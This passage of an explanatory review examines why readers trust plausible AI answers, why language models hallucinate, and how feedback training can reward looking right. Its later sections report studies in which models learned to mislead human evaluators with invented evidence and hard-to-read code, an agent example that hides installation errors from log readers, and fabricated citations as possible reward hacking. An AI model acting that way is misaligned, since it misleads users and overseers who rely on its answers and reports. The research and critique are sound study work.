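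Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Compared with no citations, the effect was about *d* = 0.16 for one citation and 0.19 for five, slightly larger than the effect of text colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment and much smaller than that of repetition.

Ding and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. In their analysis, citations raised trust ratings by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving about 0.13. They report no direct test of whether this remaining gain differs from zero, and the two estimates behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so the estimates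 look more precise than they are.

It is also unclear why random citations would lower trust. Participants checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and without checking, they could not have known the citations were random. Different people saw the valid and random citations, so the difference in trust may partly reflect who happened to be in each group.

The votes on Search Arena are better evidence that relevance matters little to ordinary users. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.209). They then used a language model to compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the web page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

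These results are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues point out. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also make more claims or cover more of the question, and users may have voted for it for those reasons. But if users had been checking the sources, irrelevant citations should have helped an answer less than supporting ones.

#### Readers who know the subject

Researchers seem harder to impress, at least when they judge answers about research. *SciArena* reports that its voters clearly preferred relevant citations that support the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes, cast by 102 researchers, accounting for each answer's length and content. It found that more citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning, by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation. More varied sources increased it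 by 1.8 points, and length had no significant effect.

Both papers draw on the same website, so they don't independently confirm each other. But Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate set of 169 comparisons by specialists, who also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. In both sets, the judges had access to the cited sources.

*OmniScientist* (2025) reports that evaluators of AI-written literature reviews consistently preferred those with more citations, even when the text discussed each reference only briefly. The paper attributes this to the academic look of a page full of citation markers. The evaluators may also have valued broad coverage, which is reasonable for a literature review.

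#### Whether citations deserve this trust

Work published in 2026 suggests that ordinary users still rarely check the citations in AI answers. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they needed to check them. Chatbot design may contribute to this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examines 1,517 references from nine systems and concludes that current designs often present references as static decoration instead of helping users verify claims.

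The quality of an answer's sources is also hard to judge from its text. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluates a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union ahead of a national referendum. The answers were fluent and on topic, but expert reviewers objected to a cited source in more than a third of those that relied on web search, nearly always because the source was untrustworthy or irrelevant.

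An answer can be right even if its source is poor, so this finding is about the citations and not the accuracy of the service. None of these studies compares how often right and wrong answers have citations, so they can't show whether having a citation is a sign that an answer is right. Readers learn more if they open the citation, because a source that supports the claim is much stronger evidence than the presence of a link.

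Readers can respond well to plain, informative notes about sources. Łajewska and Balog gave 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, and deliberately made one answer in each pair better by generating it from relevant documents. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with truthful notes attached. Some notes listed the supporting passages or warned that an answer had "no traceable origin", and others pointed out topics that an answer had missed.

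The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. Favourable notes appeared only on better answers and warnings only on worse ones, but even with the notes the workers failed to choose the better answer in 45% of cases, often because they found the other one clearer or more practical. Six people supplied 60% of the judgments, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks.

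### Layout, vocabulary and the "AI" label

There is much less evidence about layout. Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, in 544 votes on a general chat website. For tasks such as editing text, users tended to prefer the version without search, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.077). That version often used lists and headings, so the researchers suggest that presentation may have influenced the votes. But the versions also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence at most that layout affected users' choices.

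Warren and colleagues tested one aspect of layout by showing the same statement of confidence either as a small label or in a more prominent chat bubble. The choice made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the answer was, but their overall impression of the chatbot was slightly better with the small label (*d* = 0.13). The experiment changed the layout of a notice under the answer, so it doesn't show what headings or bullet points within the answer would do.

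Technical vocabulary may also make an answer seem right. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a lay reader convinced by medical terms, but they don't measure how common this reaction is. Some of Sharma and colleagues' participants said that *informal* language made a response more trustworthy and that metaphors made it less so. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated the medical answer as less accurate than the other two, although it was full of terms such as "maintenance dose". But people are probably more cautious about drugs than about house plants, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary. A proper test would present the same claim in technical and plain words.

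Labeling an answer as AI-written might lower or raise its plausibility. Ding and colleagues describe arguments for both: people may prefer information from other people, or they may see a machine as more impartial. Their experiment can't show which effect the label has, and neither can the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues or Warren and colleagues, because all the participants knew they were judging a model's answers. To measure the effect, researchers need to show readers the same answer, telling some that an AI wrote it and others that a person did.

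Whatever its effect, the label can't help readers tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. It appears on every answer, right or wrong, so the term in brackets in the formula is exactly 1. The label can only inform readers' trust in the system as a whole, such as when they choose between a chatbot and a doctor.

### When raters try to judge each quality separately

People may still rely on such cues when they rate an answer's correctness, relevance and sources separately. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that these separate ratings tended to merge. Three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat) in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts assessed the same answers and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments.

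| Round | Prompts | Subject | Form of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Real events, such as the Olympic Games | Scores from 1 to 5 on named criteria |
| 2 | 7 | Everyday problems, such as a delayed bus | Scores from 1 to 5 on questions, without naming the criteria |
| 3 | 6 | Traps, such as events that never happened | Yes-or-no reports of errors, with comments |

In the first round, the evaluators confused correctness, relevance and groundedness (whether sources support the answer) with depth. They also confused correctness with bias and consistency, and relevance with several other criteria. The confusion with depth fits the analysts' observation that evaluators rewarded long answers and wanted more detail than the prompt had asked for. One evaluator faulted a clear and complete answer for being "too brief".

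In the second round, the evaluators also tended to associate credibility with the number of references, and seldom checked systematically whether these were genuine or relevant. Gemini's answer to the question about bus passengers' rights was 1,551 words long and Le Chat's was 386, but the analysts found that the longer answer was not proportionately better. The evaluators did not always object to Gemini's dense text and many references.

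In the third round, Gemini was asked what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI in education. It correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported a problem.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied increasingly on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and both evaluators and analysts reported a heavy mental load. The study can't establish that load was the cause, because the prompts, the form of assessment and possibly the chatbots changed between rounds, and no comparison group had lighter work. The evidence is mostly qualitative, drawn from interpreting comments rather than measuring how much a longer answer raised a score.

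The sample was also very small, with only five judges, all from one Portuguese research team that studies communication technologies. The first-round results exclude citation ratings because of an error in preparing the materials. The study illustrates how experienced people can mistake depth for correctness, but it doesn't estimate how often others do so.

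## Why language models produce errors that sound right

Researchers call plausible falsehoods from language models "hallucinations". They attribute these errors partly to how models learn from text and partly to how developers test the models.

### Writing what usually comes next

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as optimizing for plausibility, because a single score combines everything that makes a person likely to continue a text in a particular way. A true continuation scores better only to the extent that truth affects what people write.

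The most likely continuation of a text is often also true. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The most common continuation in the training text is "Neil Armstrong", which is correct. Problems start when the text strongly suggests what kind of thing comes next but not which one.

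The title of an obscure dissertation is a good example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's. It is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT's answer can be followed piece by piece, in the order in which the model wrote it:

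| ChatGPT's next words | What would be typical here | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A year early in his career | 2001 |
| CMU | A university known for computer science | CMU |
| Boosting, | A technique from machine learning | Probabilistic |
| Online Algorithms, | After a comma, a second topic | and on-line methods |
| and Other Topics | An end to the list | (nothing similar) |
| in Machine Learning | His field | in machine learning |

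The probabilities behind this answer are not public, but the model might have given 2002 a probability of 30%, 2001 a probability of 25%, and nearby years the rest. The reader sees only "2002", which looks as definite as Armstrong's name. The model then continues from its own words, so once it has written "Boosting" and a comma, it can no longer produce the real title, and the most typical continuation is another topic.

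If each of the six pieces above had a 70% chance of being right, given the pieces before it, the chance of getting them all right would be about 12% (0.7 to the sixth power). But every piece fits the ones around it, so the result looks like a real reference. The other two chatbots also supplied a suitable title, a well-known university and a year, but both got all three wrong.

### Why error-free text would not be enough

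A model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of generating statements with the task of recognizing valid ones.

Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take it. Count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. A model that does badly on this test must also generate many errors:

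error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often real text contains them. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by closing it.

If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the model's best prediction is to give each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the model classifies them all as wrong, including the true one. True statements make up half the test, and the model gets all of them wrong and the rest right, so its error rate on the test is 50%. With *δ* at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 ×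 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date would be wrong.

The general result follows from similar reasoning. When a model gives a true statement too little probability, the missing probability must be spread over other statements, and usually far more of those are false than true.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of similar questions will be about birthdays that don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model should get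 at least about that share wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

This theory explains invented references less well, including the court cases that lawyers have cited from chatbots. Authors, journals and libraries mention the same publication many times, so few references should be one-off facts, yet models have often invented them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the cause may be how a model stores information. A neural network records titles less reliably than a database would.

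The theory also leaves out errors in the training text, which models can copy. These errors may seem especially plausible because many readers already hold the misconceptions that appear often in the text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory did not define truth separately from its source documents. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

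Not every chatbot has to hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never do so. The theorem doesn't rule out such a program, because its output would be a poor imitation of human text. Developers could also teach a model to admit ignorance after pretraining.

### Tests that reward guessing

One reason language models still guess rather than answer "I don't know", according to Kalai and colleagues, is that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead lost 3 points, the same guess would average 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so leaving the question blank would score higher.

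| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In general, if a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 makes this threshold 75%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for that threshold as 2.)

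Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have scored "I don't know" below a fairly good answer that contained falsehoods. Developers use such scores to decide which training methods to keep and which models to release.

On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the questions and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still got slightly more of them right than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

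A method that reduces hallucinations can therefore appear to make a model worse. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, but with a penalty of one point for each error, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

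The paper also tested the models with the scoring rule written into each question. They declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking method, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

Smaller models may barely respond to the size of a penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave a similar rule to twelve versions of small, downloadable models. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference.

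These results show that models guess too much for the stakes, but they don't show that grading caused this. Testing that would require training the same model under different scoring rules. There is some evidence that the later stages of training, which include RLHF, make invented references more common. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at various stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% after pretraining alone and 56.7% after the later stages. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the fully trained models, but lowered it in three of the four models that had only been pretrained.

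A fake citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check, so training may have rewarded language models for making citations up. But models might instead make them up because they learned to follow instructions, including requests for sources. Naboulsi concludes that the first explanation is possible but unproven.

### Do models aim only at plausibility?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who, unlike a liar, is indifferent to whether a statement is true. They argue that ChatGPT's output fits this definition even when it is correct, because the system's purpose is to produce text that seems human. They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system tried to perceive the world and failed.

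In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a model's answer as a walk through a network of tokens, in which each step follows learned probabilities and nothing inside the system separates true continuations from false ones. They argue that making a model larger improves its fluency but doesn't change this. They call the result "epistemia", in which linguistic plausibility replaces the evaluation of evidence and people feel that they know something without having judged it.

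The term comes from earlier research by Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who compared how models and people judge the reliability of news outlets. The models' ratings were often close to those of experts, but seemed to rest on associations between words.

These critics are right about the goal of pretraining. As Floridi and colleagues note, a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. But the goal alone doesn't determine what a model learns. People write a great deal that is true, so a model that has learned facts about the world should be better at predicting their text.

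Measurements inside models suggest that this happens. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. Moon also cites research that found that models' internal states contain further information about their errors, and evidence that confidence influences when a model declines to answer.

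The system therefore has some signals that help separate truth from falsehood, but these may partly measure familiarity. A model could be confident of a popular myth because the myth appears often in its training text.

Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether models can go against familiar patterns by describing the rules of fictional languages to several models without giving examples. Under these rules, following common word patterns would often produce the wrong output. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. Simple statistics about which words occur together can't explain this, although the researchers also found that such patterns still strongly constrain what models write. A model that can follow an unfamiliar rule may also still not know whether a statement about the world is true.

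Many developers now add a stage of training for correctness, in which they give the model mathematics or programming problems and reward it when a computer confirms that the answer is right. A solution that only looks right gets no reward, so the argument from the system's purpose doesn't apply to this stage. DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way. Kalai and colleagues report that an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, answered 2 or 3 all ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Writing out the steps may have helped as much as the rewards did, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

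Machine-checked proofs are stronger evidence because in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, a single invalid step makes the whole proof fail, however convincing it looks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two results from 2026, AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Familiarity can't account for a proof that nobody had written before. The checker helps by rejecting failed attempts, but long proofs have so many possible steps that a system that found valid steps only by luck would never finish.

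So models can do much more than imitate the look of a correct answer, at least where their answers can be checked. The critics' case is strongest for obscure facts about people, books and events, where there is little training text and no automatic check.

Epistemia is also partly a claim about readers, which evidence about models can't refute, because people could accept answers without judging them even if the answers were nearly always right. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) agrees that the danger is real but attributes it to the separation between generated text and the human practices of interpreting and verifying it. On that view, better models alone wouldn't remove the danger.

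### How often current models are wrong

Error rates depend so much on the questions that no single figure is meaningful. The scores in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues imply that GPT-5 answered about 44% of the questions wrongly on SimpleQA, which is difficult by design. Newer models still invent answers when the subject is obscure enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives examples from ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were asked about small details of films, such as the animal on the bow of a pirate ship.

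Kelly and colleagues tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions came in groups of four, with only minor differences within each group. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their chance of getting all four questions in a group right, on four tries each, averaged 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on the first measure and 92.4% on the second.

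The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these error rates don't reflect everyday use. Human volunteers working without tools got 91% of a sample of the questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try.

If each try had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Asking the same question again would not expose those errors, because the answers would agree.

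Some of the errors also resemble those expected from next-token training. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Another 73% of wrong answers were mistakes in reading images.

#### Why rarer errors may be harder to notice

A reader who checks ten answers from a system that is wrong 20% of the time has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the chance is 18%. Someone could check a good system's answers regularly for weeks and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

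Warning signs also become less useful as systems improve. Suppose vague wording is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. By the odds rule for cues, vague wording should raise the chance of an error from 20% to 43% in the weaker system, but only from 2% to 6% in the better one.

The errors that remain may be subtler, too. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the wrong answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. They also found that the kinds of question hardest for people tended to be easier for models, and vice versa. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did worse at counting objects. A reader who checks only the answers to questions that seem hard will therefore often miss the models' errors.

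These are reasons to expect people to miss errors more often when errors are rare, but Kelly and colleagues tested models, not readers. Even if people do, they may still be better off with a more accurate system. In the earlier example, 14% of the answers that the reader of the plain style accepted were wrong. If the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 98% and the reader stopped noticing any errors, that share would fall to about 2%.

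## What happens when training rewards answers that look right

Training a model on people's judgments of its answers can also encourage plausible errors, because people judge answers partly by how they look. The harm depends on how far those judgments differ from the truth and how much the model can learn to exploit the difference.

### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards, or ways of scoring an output:

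- The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, such as whether an answer is correct. Finding this out may take several experts with no time limit, so it is too expensive for large-scale training.
- The human reward is the judgment of individual people who have limited time.
- The training reward is a cheap, automatic imitation of those judgments, usually the score from a reward model.

Only the training reward acts on the model directly. Developers hope that raising it will raise the other two as well.

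Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a long document and gets 50 right. Hurried readers accept 60% of answers that have no quotation and 80% of answers that have one, whether or not the answer is correct. A reward model trained on their judgments will give higher scores to answers with quotations. If the model then learns to put a quotation, real or invented, in every answer, the number of answers readers accept rises from 60 to 80, while the number of correct answers stays at 50.

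Being right does not raise this model's score, because the readers accept right and wrong answers equally often. If they accepted right answers more often, the model could also raise its score by becoming more accurate, and the result would depend partly on whether it was easier to learn to be right or to look right.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves formally that this problem can arise when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did, such as when a ChatGPT user rates an answer without seeing the web pages the answer draws on.

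Each course of events has a real value and an apparent value, which is what the evaluator expects it to be worth given what they saw and what they believe about what they didn't see. If the same events always look the same to the evaluator, standard RLHF with unlimited data learns the apparent value and trains the system to maximize it.

The evaluator overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others. On average,

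apparent value − real value = overestimation − underestimation.

If the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower real value, so its apparent value minus its real value is larger. This means that the evaluator overestimates it more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure "deceptive inflation", in which the system looks better by increasing the evaluator's overestimation. They call the second "overjustification", in which the system reduces underestimation in a way that makes the result worse. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

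In one of their examples, an agent has the task of installing software, and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 10 points, skipping is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user doesn't know to fix it. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the installation, so the evaluator gives an empty log an expected score of −0.8.

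| The agent's choice | Real value, on average | Apparent value, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.8 |
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Training on the apparent values teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, the incentive disappears only if the evaluator believes that more than 62.5% of empty logs come from hidden failures.

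An evaluator who is too suspicious can also train the agent to do worse. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 10, a success with a long log is worth 8, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or that the agent did nothing, a quiet success appears to be worth 5, so the agent learns to produce the long log. If the evaluator is instead too trusting, and is 90% sure that silence means success, doing nothing appears to be worth 9.

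Simple simulated agents changed their behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues also gave the learning system a correct description of the evaluator's beliefs, which produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases, one of them by luck. But nobody can describe a real person's beliefs in such detail, and even a correct description would not be enough in the first example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors.

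When an answer can only be right or wrong, and the evaluator either accepts or rejects it, the equation becomes

share accepted − share correct = share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected.

If training raises approval and leaves accuracy unchanged, evaluators must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues measured these quantities with real people, using two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems from a set called APPS.

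For QuALITY, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For APPS, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Each task had 250 questions, and evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

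The researchers trained the QuALITY model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was specific to the task and had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. The other was general and had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, there was too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This rule imitates the human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. It agreed with the evaluators' judgments almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators).

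| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed. The figures also imply that they turned down more right answers. If accuracy was exactly flat, a 6-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in errors mean that wrongly accepted answers increased by about 11 points and wrongly rejected ones by about 5. (An evaluator who chose "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer.)

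The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The evaluators also don't seem to have tried less hard, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, sometimes starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. After RLHF, the model supported one option throughout and used invented evidence more effectively. In one argument about the funding of academic journals, made-up statistics led the evaluator to agree.

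After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. They also had fewer of the obvious bugs that evaluators looked for first. On one problem, a program written after RLHF passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout revealed the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance.

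As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the oracle reward, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less than it had in the original training. On QuALITY, the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so its explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone would have preferred the one that had learned to mislead.

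### What a re-examination found

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

On QuALITY, the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument during training, not the story, so they could assess how good the argument sounded but not whether it matched the text. The model being trained received only the opening of each story, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them did not.

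A model in this position has little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, but it is clearly rewarded for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and argued for it regardless of the question.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although an appendix gives 36% and 70%. The reward model's score also rose, so the training reward and the oracle reward now moved together.

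To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but cut the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text had prevented the original model from improving. In the original experiment, however, accuracy had fallen slightly as the reward rose, and this did not happen again. They therefore consider the result fragile. But their test was stricter than it needed to be, because the original claim was only that approval rose without a gain in accuracy.

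The programming task had milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or the task-specific reward on QuALITY, and they used no human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF.

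The original authors replied that the design was deliberate. They said that common training software cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on full documents. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing story.

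The critics have the stronger argument about what the experiment represents. A developer who noticed that the reward model couldn't see the source would normally fix it, and a reader of the paper would not guess this setup. The size of the effect on QuALITY is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general.

But the human evaluators did have the full passage, and they still accepted many more wrong answers after training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to mislead people, without being instructed to, when its reward depends on how an argument sounds and not on whether it is true. The programming result is weakened less, because running a program on two tests gives real but incomplete information about whether it works.

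Some real tasks resemble the flawed setup. For example, a person who rates a summary of a 300-page report without reading the report is in much the same position as that reward model. Neither study measured how often developers train on such ratings.

### Biases in reward models

Even when a reward model has all the relevant information, its scores can misrepresent what people like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of these features. For example, one response said that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the other said that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people and four reward models compared the responses in each of 100 pairs per feature.

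The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of those about jargon and vagueness. They came closest to people on list formatting, which both usually preferred. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to prefer responses with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models were clearly more likely to prefer them (+0.36).

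The reward models probably learned some of this from weak patterns in their training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the people who supplied the data chose that response only 54.4% of the time, and they may have preferred it for other qualities that tended to appear alongside jargon. A reward model can't easily separate jargon from those qualities, so it may give higher scores for the jargon itself.

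Here, the reward model's scores differ from human judgment, so training against it could produce vague, jargon-filled text that people don't like. Developers can notice this problem more easily than the one in the QuALITY experiment, where the reward matched mistaken human judgments. They would dislike the vague text themselves, but a plausible error is harder for them to spot because they are human readers too.

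Unreliable ratings may make reward models rely more on such features. In one experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In some trials, the page that asked for the explanation showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and often praised the response they had rejected. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but it is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because real rating platforms don't swap people's choices.

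Wu also trained reward models on data in which a known share of the labels had been reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. When half were reversed, the labels contained no information about quality, but a reward model trained on them still ranked responses, partly by length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

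Wu used these reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. When half the labels were reversed, a reward model trained on the intact data scored the chosen responses no higher than random ones. But the faulty model's own scores for the chosen responses kept rising as it had more to choose from.

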